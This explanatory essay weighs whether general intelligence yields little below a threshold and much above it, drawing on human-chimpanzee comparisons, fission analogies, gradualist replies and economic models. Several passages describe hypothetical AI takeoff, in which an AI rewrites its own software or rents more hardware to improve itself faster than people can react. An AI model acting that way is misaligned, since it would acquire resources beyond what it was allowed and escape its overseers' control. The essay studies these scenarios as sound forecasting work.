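# Does General Intelligence Have a Threshold Below Which It Yields Almost Nothing?

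## What a threshold in the returns to intelligence would be

The returns to intelligence are what an animal, a person or a machine gains in output, wealth or power by becoming better at mental work. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, rather than skill at one thing such as chess. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how the returns change as ability increases. Some expect each improvement to yield roughly as much as the one before. Others think ability yields almost nothing below a critical level and a great deal above it.

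The idea of a critical level owes much of its appeal to a comparison between humans, who have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees, which crack nuts with stones. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that both brains have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that humans have roughly four times as much cortex and six times as much prefrontal cortex as chimpanzees, and seem to get more than four times the practical return.

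Whether the returns to intelligence have a threshold matters for economics because AI developers are making machines more capable each year, and forecasters have to estimate what that will be worth. Their estimates vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the United States up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth; in its extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year. Technologists and economists have continued to disagree widely even when they had incentives to find common ground, according to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). If the returns have a threshold, small economic effects today are weak evidence about the next few years, since output stays low until ability reaches that threshold.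 If the returns rise smoothly, forecasters can extrapolate from today's effects. If they flatten out, even very capable machines might change growth only a little.

### The chain from resources to value

The path from a bigger brain to a Moon landing has at least three steps, though arguments about intelligence often treat it as one. First, resources such as neurons or computing power produce cognitive ability, which means how well an individual or a system does on mental tasks by some stated test. Second, ability produces output, such as tools, proofs and working software. Third, output earns money or confers power, depending on who wants it and what else is available. Any of these steps could contain a threshold, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

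Computer chess shows how ability can grow with resources. Yudkowsky notes that a chess program running on exponentially more computing power searches only linearly deeper, and that the extra depth seems to bring linear gains in Elo rating, a scale on which a given gap between two players implies the same odds of winning at any level. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points, so each extra processor adds less than the one before. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson at MIT take a similar view of current AI. In their model, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises, the capability gains from raw computing power shrink substantially over time, and even the companies that scale fastest could end up with little or no advantage on prominent capability metrics.

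The surroundings can create a threshold in how ability translates into output. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a group that studies past technologies to forecast AI, gives the example of boats. Builders improve a boat in small steps, and after one of those steps it can reach the next island. The jump comes from the distance between the islands, so nobody could find it by inspecting only the boat.

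Prices make a threshold in the last link. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can give a research task either to a person or to a machine. Let H be what a unit of human work produces and w its wage; let m be what a unit of machine work produces and μ its cost. The laboratory uses the machine only if it gets at least as much per dollar, that is, if m/μ ≥ H/w. So the machine must reach a minimum productivity (output per unit of work, in this case) of

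m_min = Hμ/w.

If a researcher costs $50 an hour and the machine $5, the machine is worth using only if it is at least one tenth as productive as the researcher. Below that level it is worth nothing. The level depends on relative costs, not on anything about intelligence itself, so halving the machine's cost halves the level. Above it, in Jones's model, a 1% improvement in the machines raises the pace of research by at most 1%, and by less as the machines get better. *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported another proposal, by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors, who place one threshold at competence in individual tasks and another at coordination within firms.

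Even where usefulness jumps at a threshold, value for money may not, because makers will spend more to reach it. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Makers whose guns fire at 100 metres a second would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. Buyers would be offered a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed would jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not know how well the historical record supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since their explosive power per unit of mass jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump too.

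Separating the links also clarifies who disagrees with whom. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) recounts how AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. Largely for that reason, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in capabilities is under way but consider economic growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Their doubts concern the later links, so they can accept almost everything Patel reports about mathematics.

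### Thresholds and other steep curves

The marginal return to ability is the extra output from a small increase in ability when all other inputs stay the same. Returns are convex when marginal returns grow as ability grows. A threshold is a narrower concept than convexity, meaning a level of ability below which output is near zero and above which it rises steeply. Saturation means that marginal returns fall towards zero as ability grows.

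The table shows four invented curves that all end at or near 100. For ability a, the straight line is 10a, the power curve is a⁴/100 and the S-curve is 100/(1 + e^(5−a)). The threshold curve stays at zero up to level 6 and then gains 25 per level.

| Ability | Straight line | Power curve | Threshold | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.16 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.81 | 0 | 11.9 |
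| 4 | 40 | 2.56 | 0 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 6.25 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 12.96 | 0 | 73.1 |
| 7 | 70 | 24.01 | 25 | 88.1 |
| 8 | 80 | 40.96 | 50 | 95.3 |
| 9 | 90 | 65.61 | 75 | 98.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 100.00 | 100 | 99.3 |

The power curve stays close to zero at first and then rises steeply. Its first four values are all below 3, and its last step alone adds 34. Someone who saw only its values at levels 3 and 10, which are 0.81 and 100, would have trouble telling it from the threshold curve, whose values there are 0 and 100. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans has the same limitation because it supplies only two points.

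Yet the power curve has no critical level. Doubling ability multiplies output by 16 from any starting point, whether output rises from 0.01 to 0.16 or from 6.25 to 100. The stretch from 0 to 5, enlarged to fill the page, looks the same as the stretch from 0 to 10, whereas the kink in the threshold curve stays at level 6 at any scale. A forecaster at level 5 could therefore use the record so far to predict output at level 10 on the power curve, but not on the threshold curve, where every output so far would be zero.

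The S-curve's returns are convex up to level 5 and then saturate, with the last step adding only 1.1. A forecaster who had seen only the lower half might mistake it for the power curve.

A rise can also be very fast without any threshold. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

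Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they call a "threshold effect" through nuclear fission, which involves a feedback loop. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If you start with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.9, about 5 remain after fifty rounds; if k is 1.1, there are about 117,000. Adding uranium raises k smoothly, but the reaction switches from dying out to growing as k passes 1. Before the first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody has a comparable calculation for minds, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how far current AI is from any such threshold.

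The analogy needs a counterpart to k, and the usual candidate is AI that builds better AI. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which a machine's capability contributes to its own growth and a single parameter sets the returns to scale. In the model, growth falls towards zero if returns are decreasing, and capability reaches infinity in finite time if they are increasing.

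In economics, increasing returns to scale means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. The term refers to the quantity of inputs, so a firm that doubles its staff and machines and produces two and a half times as much has increasing returns to scale even if nobody on the staff has become more intelligent.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure far above what its past trend predicts. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Computer chess made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years are rare, and the group had verified only about five of them. A discontinuity appears when a measure is plotted against time, and a threshold appears when returns are plotted against ability, so either can occur without the other. On the threshold curve, a species that takes a million years to climb from level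 6 to level 7 shows no jump in any one century. On the straight line, a laboratory that goes from level 3 to level 8 in one year still shows a large jump.

Much of the argument about AI is about time in this sense. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who counts as the gradualist in the debate covered by Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years.

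### The problem of scale

All these curves need a scale of ability for the horizontal axis. There is no natural one, and IQ is the obvious candidate. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Later test makers replaced the quotient with a bell curve centred on 100, usually with a standard deviation of 15, as *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* recounts. A modern score therefore shows where a person ranks among others. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Haier (2014) explains that a score of 130 puts someone in the top 2% of the population but does not make that person 30% smarter than someone with 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and argues that the scores are at best ordinal, because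 current knowledge does not support the assumption that equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in the underlying attribute all along the scale.

This undermines many claims about the shape of returns. If people with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 produce 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of something a day, returns are convex in IQ. But test makers fit IQ scores to a bell curve by convention. They could have fitted the same ranks to a lopsided curve on which these four people score 100, 200, 400 and 800, and returns would then be linear. Stretching the scale further would make returns diminish. The power curve in the table also becomes a straight line if level a is relabeled a⁴.

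A strict threshold depends less on the choice of scale, because output that is exactly zero over a range stays zero however the intelligence axis is stretched. Stretching can still make that range cover a tiny part of the axis or most of it, and in real data "exactly zero" and "very small" are hard to tell apart.

Even the ranking of intelligence is in doubt across species, or between people and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any single score then depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and for every set of weights, another that is about as plausible gives a very different result. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, describes intelligence as a conversion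 ratio with an upper bound. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he says improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller.

Claims about the shape of the curve are firm only when the horizontal axis measures something with natural units, so that "twice as much" has a definite meaning. Examples are neurons, computing power, people, years and error rates. For individual minds, Haier points to response time in milliseconds, a measure the psychologist Arthur Jensen had advocated. With error rates, one can sometimes derive the curve mathematically, so its shape doesn't depend on the choice of test. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) gives the example of a skill that passes from learner to learner. If each learner copies it correctly with probability p, the expected length of the chain is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%.

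The comparison between humans and chimpanzees meets this standard for brains, which anatomists can measure, but not for returns. "More than four times the real-world return" has no unit until someone says what they are counting.

### The four positions

On the threshold view, a modest growth in general intelligence carried human ancestors past a critical level, and machines may cross one too. Gradualists such as Christiano reply that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, and that usefulness should grow more smoothly in AI because developers do select for it. On the cultural view, the decisive change was learning from other people, which let knowledge build up over generations and across growing populations. On the saturation view, returns flatten as intelligence rises because a lack of other inputs soon limits what better thinking can achieve.

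## The case for a threshold: small changes in the brain, large changes in power

The argument from chimpanzees has three premises. Human and chimpanzee brains share a layout, apart from some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans. The human brain evolved gradually, through ancestors whose brains kept getting slightly bigger and slightly better. Humans can nevertheless do vastly more than chimpanzees. If all three premises hold, our ancestors' abilities must at some point have begun to grow much faster than their brains improved. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a trip to the Moon in which hominids took millions of years to get halfway and two days to finish. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* treats this acceleration as evidence for at least one threshold effect.

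The argument is appealing partly because it does not depend on a theory of intelligence. Anyone who rejects it has to deny a premise or name something else that changed. A larger population is not enough of an explanation because, as Yudkowsky observes, no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output.

The argument also suggests that people misjudge differences in ability, since they tend to treat the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee as about equal to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises Yudkowsky's objection that the first gap is immense and the second trivial, whether measured by evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure or performance on tasks. On that scale, a machine improving at a steady pace would seem stuck below the human range for a long time and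 then pass through it quickly.

### The multiplication factor

It is easier to accept that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect when there is a mechanism to explain it. Yudkowsky uses the example of nuclear fission, in which the reaction grows once the multiplication factor k passes 1. He warns that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that the comparison proves nothing about minds.

In Chicago in 1942, Fermi's team raised k by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile. After each of several six-inch steps, the neutron level climbed and then settled. The level settles when k is below 1 and a few stray neutrons keep arriving, because each stray neutron leads to a total of only 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing. At k = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes.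 When the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, the level had doubled 14 times, growing about 16,000-fold.

The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. In a nuclear explosion k is around 2.3, so ten rounds multiply the neutrons about 4,000 times.

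Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that uses its ability to improve itself, and describes three possible values of its k. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of work on self-improvement yield a gain of only log(w), because good ideas run out quickly. With w = 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and reinvesting again leaves it at 6.915 to three decimal places. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.

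If k is just above 1, the result is "combustion", a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, machines would gradually join the world economy, which has grown exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding, and slowly raise its growth rate. If prompt k is well above 1, the result is the "explosion" that Yudkowsky expects. An AI rewrites its software or rents more hardware, and reinvests the gains long before anyone could build a new chip factory. Farming, science and computers brought large gains even though people couldn't use those gains to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could do the equivalent of both.

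The threshold at k = 1 concerns how ability produces more ability, while the threshold in the argument from chimpanzees concerns how ability produces power. Whether a system crosses the k = 1 threshold depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Hominids never redesigned their own brains, so their success is not an example of an intelligence explosion. An AI could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

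### The argument from brain size

Yudkowsky's evidence that returns hold up as minds improve is the amount of energy brains use. The human brain takes roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a little extra energy led to more surviving offspring when it went to the immune system than when it went to the brain, natural selection would favor animals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems until the advantage was gone. Near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy therefore adds the same fitness, meaning reproductive success, whichever organ receives it.

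Suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy. If further thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy to the rest of the body. Yudkowsky compares this to a household whose rooms are already as bright as anyone wants, where more efficient bulbs lower the electricity bill. But if further thinking is still useful, and more neurons still produce more of it, the brain should grow, because each unit of energy now produces more useful thinking. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when each unit does more work. Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that, as hominids evolved, larger brains kept improving their thinking, which kept adding to their fitness.

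This rules out strongly diminishing returns, as Yudkowsky says, but it leaves room for moderately diminishing ones. Let a be the amount of thinking that a unit of energy buys, E the energy that goes to the brain, and c the fitness that a unit of energy would bring elsewhere in the body. Suppose that fitness rises only with the square root of thinking. Selection then favours the value of E that maximises √(aE) − cE, which is

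E = a/(4c²).

If fitness rises with the square root of thinking, brains that become four times as efficient also become four times as large. They do sixteen times as much thinking, and each additional unit of thinking adds a quarter as much fitness as before. If fitness rose with the logarithm of thinking, the best brain size would be E = 1/c, and better algorithms would not change it. In this simple model, brain growth therefore rules out returns that flatten as fast as a logarithm, but it does not show that returns were constant or convex.

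The argument from chimpanzees is also hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population, and if it does, Yudkowsky notes, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For a 3% advantage among 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. If the advantage is a thousand times smaller, the chance falls to 0.006% and the time rises to 875,000 generations, longer than the few hundred thousand generations that separate humans from chimpanzees. So improvements to the hominid brain must have raised fitness noticeably as they arrived. If extra ability had been worth almost nothing below some critical level, the extra brain tissue would have been a burden to every ancestor below that level, and selection would have removed it. The argument assumes that the brain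 grew gradually, which makes a threshold in fitness unlikely. A threshold in power remains possible, but it has to lie in whatever connects fitness to power.

### What the brain argument leaves open

Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it comes from how the brain works and only secondarily from its size. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if evolution could have made a human by enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, by a factor of four, it would have done so much sooner. The fourfold increase therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of enlarging a brain without changing its algorithms. It does refute the idea that better thinking always requires exponentially more hardware, because hominids did not need a brain a hundred times larger.

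It is also unclear why the brain stopped growing after a fourfold increase. Difficult childbirth limits a baby's head size, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so Yudkowsky doubts that there has been strong recent selection for size. Differences among people are weak evidence, because brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or parasites could explain part of that. Yudkowsky concludes that for computing power "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed", since better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do.

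Selection for intelligence may also have intensified as hominids came to compete with their brains more than with teeth or strength. The last two million years may therefore have included far more of this selection than the fossil dates suggest. Yudkowsky acknowledges that, in that case, even linear returns to selection could have produced a huge cognitive gap.

Some gains can happen only once. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so human knowledge accumulates across people and centuries. If we credit part of our ability to build nuclear weapons to writing, we cannot also credit that part to larger brains. Yudkowsky imagines that a thousand individuals who accumulate 1% of one another's knowledge can outcompete a hundred million who accumulate none. A thousand with perfect accumulation might still lose to a hundred million at 1%, because the first percentage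 point made most of the difference. Abstraction may be another such gain. Humans can think about the number thirty-seven and some can learn linear algebra, and perhaps no comparable barrier remains. If gains like these explain most of the human lead over chimpanzees, we should not expect a machine that is better than humans to gain a similar lead over us.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominids crossed such thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over them "rather than 10% or 0.03%". The printing press brought returns that seem to exceed those of speech or writing, which is odd if the first step in communication had captured nearly all the gains. Machines could go further by copying whole skills from one to another. These are reasonable grounds for expecting more thresholds, but they don't show where one lies. Yudkowsky also admits that growth records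 can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain.

### The 2025 version

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* is part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it puts more weight on size. It describes the human brain as basically a larger and slightly upgraded version of chimpanzee hardware. It suggests that an AI model three or four times larger than today's might be enough to cross a critical threshold, although a new architecture and a decade of research might also be necessary.

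According to a note to the text, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five quadruplings. The growth made the models far more useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI has not yet got "all the way". So a fourfold increase in size has no special power by itself, and design again looks more important, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013.

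Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the human threshold was. Their candidates include communication and the grasp of abstract concepts that made it so valuable. It may also have been something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before the combination worked. They also doubt that machines must meet the same thresholds. AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so acquiring either may do less for them than it did for hominids. However, poor long-term memory or continuous learning could limit them in ways it never limited humans. A system might suddenly become much more capable if one such deficit were fixed, or if AI began building better AI in a feedback loop.

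The book's main argument requires only that machines keep improving until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat a threshold as a serious possibility without having to establish that one exists. Thresholds matter to them because they would leave less time to react.

### Generality as all or nothing

Other writers hold that generality does not come in degrees. The physicist Deutsch (2019) defines thinking as the creation of explanatory knowledge, and argues that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create it in fundamentally the same way. A being either has this ability or lacks it. The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity* summarises Deutsch's case as saying that nothing limits what a being with the ability can come to understand. Part of the argument is that a person with a pencil, paper and enough time can run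 any program that a general-purpose computer can. Apes, on this view, lack the ability. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch denies that an ape's ability to recognise itself in a mirror hints at general intelligence.

Deutsch calls such a change a "jump to universality", a term that covers more than brains. A Times Higher Education review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* applies it to Western society, whose success Deutsch attributes to open criticism and the correction of mistakes. Athens flourished this way, while Sparta, which suppressed change, did not. But Deutsch thinks Spartans' minds were just as universal as Athenians'. A universal mind can therefore produce very little new knowledge for a long time, so something else must cause the steep rise in output.

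Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, similarly claims that an AI system is either generally intelligent or not, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any possible computation, given enough memory and time, and a system that falls just short cannot. Ruthenis argues that humans have a comparable property because they can imagine any mathematical object and compress complicated ones into simpler ones, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Since mathematics can describe everything in the world, Ruthenis concludes, people can in principle understand everything in it, and limits of memory are only a matter of degree.

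Even on this view, the effects need not appear suddenly. Ruthenis expects a delay between the core of general intelligence forming and its effects showing, because the core may at first have little computing power, or other parts of the mind may override it. *Homo sapiens* still hunted and gathered for thousands of years after its brain reached modern size.

One commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. A computer with a single type of instruction can meet it. So can Rule 110, a row of cells that each update based only on their own state and those of their two neighbours. If minds are like computers in this respect, neural networks may have passed the test by 1995, and everything of practical interest happened afterwards. Yudkowsky, whose general outlook Ruthenis shares, had raised much the same difficulty ten years earlier. An immortal mouse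 would also pass the test. A person who cannot learn linear algebra could, with unlimited patience and paper, simulate von Neumann by hand without understanding linear algebra any better. A system's output depends on what it can work out in the time available, and that can vary enormously even among systems that could all eventually compute the same things.

Ruthenis replied to the commenter that if there were no threshold of generality, animal minds should be much more varied and baffling, and people should see octopuses carry out successful plans that nobody could understand. But people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. This is decent evidence that human understanding is unusually broad, but we would expect the same if that breadth had developed gradually.

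Recent mathematics is harder for the all-or-nothing view to explain. Ruthenis held that a system without general intelligence could not contribute novel results, and in 2023 called language models' ideas "stale". According to Patel, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Defenders of the view now have to either count such systems as generally intelligent or accept that original mathematics at the highest level does not require general intelligence. If they count the systems as generally intelligent, they also have to explain why it was so hard to notice them crossing the threshold.

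### A simple core

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes locates the threshold in research effort. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that engineers have not found and that large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the savannah.

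If engineers do find the core, Byrnes expects them to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to turn a method that seems irrelevant into superintelligence. AI 2027, a well-known forecast in the form of a story, envisions millions of person-years for the same distance. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes earlier, because a system that learns as brains do must build up its understanding from nothing, while language models get a head start by imitating human text. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take far beyond it. His argument does not require k to exceed 1, because in his account, by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the same competence already works in every other field and the decisive step has passed.

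A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out that a simple idea can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took many years of research. Developers could also combine a new method with existing language models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes responds to gradualists that smooth progress requires some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and cannot think of one. Failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence when nobody has discovered the method yet. The premise about evolution has a more basic problem. If little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, then chimpanzees must have most of the core too, and the core cannot by itself explain why only humans built rockets.

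### One species, and the wrong measure of success

All these arguments rely on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for another and considers chimpanzees that share their habitat with lions and leopards. Chimpanzees don't dominate leopards in anything like the way humans dominate chimpanzees. A believer in thresholds can reply that chimpanzees are still below the threshold, but the same observation fits any curve that starts low and steepens later.

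Yudkowsky treats the uniqueness of human intelligence as evidence. If each advance in intelligence had been much harder for evolution to make than the one before, other species should have had time to nearly catch up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence for a threshold, because hominid improvements could not spread into the chimpanzee gene pool, and without such sharing even a steady advantage can grow into a wide gap.

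Our evolutionary history may also be a biased sample, since nobody is there to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky concludes that this bias matters little for the period from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. If life had to pass several extremely improbable steps, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the history of the planets where they all happened, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to be one of those intervals. This last period of evolution was therefore probably about as easy as it looks. How much the better brain could achieve is a separate question from how easily it evolved.

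The premise about layout is weaker than it sounds, because brains with similar designs can differ greatly in function. AI Impacts points out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet this doesn't suggest that a machine with no abilities is close to human level. The small changes between ape and human brains may likewise have produced a very large change in ability. Power could then have risen in step with ability, without a threshold.

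Finally, the brain-size argument measures success by offspring, while the argument from chimpanzees measures it by technology such as rockets. These measures can differ widely. Yudkowsky mentions that von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of the century, had one child. Where mates prefer whoever seems slightly smarter, a small edge in intelligence can lead to many more offspring without a matching gain in problem-solving ability, and Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would inflate the apparent returns to intelligence. Conversely, being able to do orbital mechanics never helped a hominid leave more descendants. Christiano's reply starts from this difference between reproductive success and technological ability.

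## The gradualist reply: evolution was not selecting for what humans do well

Gradualists agree that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that chimpanzees are useless at developing technology because evolution never selected their ancestors for it. The problems chimpanzees have to solve have little to do with designing machines or doing science. Evolution tuned their brains for other things, so there may be easy improvements left in these areas, just as an athlete who has never swum can improve more in a month of lessons than an Olympic swimmer.

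In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano gives two reasons why evolution might not have selected for something so valuable. Selection does not favor skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, although their group may benefit enormously. Technological ability can therefore leap suddenly while reproductive success rises gradually. Features of human products that nobody is trying to improve also often change abruptly.

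AI developers, by contrast, choose designs for their usefulness at every stage. If an ability makes a system much more valuable, they will look for it early and accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. Christiano also argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will probably build it first. A system slightly worse than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the economy. On this view, AI development would not pass through a stage where systems are as useless as chimpanzees, because developers would have designed each system to do useful work from the start.

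Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one, and doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even the early dates in AI 2027 may be compatible with gradual progress. The same review describes a rival view, that a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks inside AI laboratories before the economy feels much effect. In that case, Christiano's argument is less reassuring for outsiders, because developers who select systems for their usefulness in AI research might see steady improvement while everyone else sees a jump on the day of release.

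Christiano's reply is compatible with all three premises of the argument from chimpanzees. He disputes the inference from evolution to engineering, and his objection succeeds only if the human jump came from something that selection neglected.

### Thresholds that developers can see coming

Katja Grace's analysis for AI Impacts makes the same argument. Selection rewarded short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear whether humans surpassed earlier hominids in this by more than those hominids surpassed other animals. If this argument is right, someone who bred apes for technology could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains and abilities like ours, only somewhat weaker. No such creature exists, so this is a prediction rather than evidence. Grace would take the opposing argument more seriously if individual people proved radically better than apes at abilities that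 evolution was plausibly optimising, or if individual ability, rather than the sharing of innovations, explained human success.

A threshold might also lie in the outside world, as with the boat and the next island. Grace's answer is the gun example, in which makers spend nearly the whole gain on reaching the valuable speed. To add prices to the example, suppose that an ordinary gun is worth $100 and costs $80 to make, leaving a surplus of $20, and that a fast gun would be worth $10,000. Nobody makes a fast gun while it costs $20,000. As methods improve, the cost falls, and a fast gun first matches the ordinary one at a cost of $9,980, when it also leaves a surplus of $20. At that point, bullet speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres a second with no change in the surplus.

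The surplus then depends on how quickly the cost keeps falling. If the cost falls by 1% over the next month, the surplus rises to about $120. If it halves, the surplus reaches $5,010, about 250 times the old one. So the argument rules out a jump when the new gun appears, but not a very steep climb straight afterwards. It also assumes that makers know about the threshold and can pay to reach it before it yields anything. Evolution could not select for a brain because it would be useful later, so hominids could cross a threshold in power without earlier investment having offset the gain. Developers who failed to notice a threshold would be in much the same position.

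Grace doubts that value often jumps, and would still want a reason to expect AI in particular to make it jump. One possible reason is competition with people. Even if no level of intelligence is inherently special, employers might not buy a machine slightly worse than a human worker, but replace the worker with a slightly better one. Grace replies that people differ in skill, and that the gap between person and machine varies by task.

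Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and the ability needed to beat the people who do them rises in even steps from level 1 to level 100. A machine that gains one level takes over one more task. If all the tasks instead required levels between 60 and 62, the same machine would take over almost no tasks up to level 60 and nearly all of them over the next two levels. Grace would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some dimension that matters almost everywhere. Yudkowsky claims this kind of narrowness when he calls the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein trivial, so evidence about how much people differ could settle the disagreement.

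Machines also don't have to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. People can supply abilities that a machine lacks, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes, whereas a wild animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. But people and machines can't lend each other every ability. A computer's speed is of little use to a human driver if the computer cannot steer safely.

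*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more general reason why jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard. When progress depends on solving several problems together, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When solutions can replace one another, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With 100 equal, independent contributions, the total varies a tenth as much, relative to its size, as each contribution does. Neither case covers a single discovery that improves all the parts at once, which is what believers in a threshold expect general intelligence to be.

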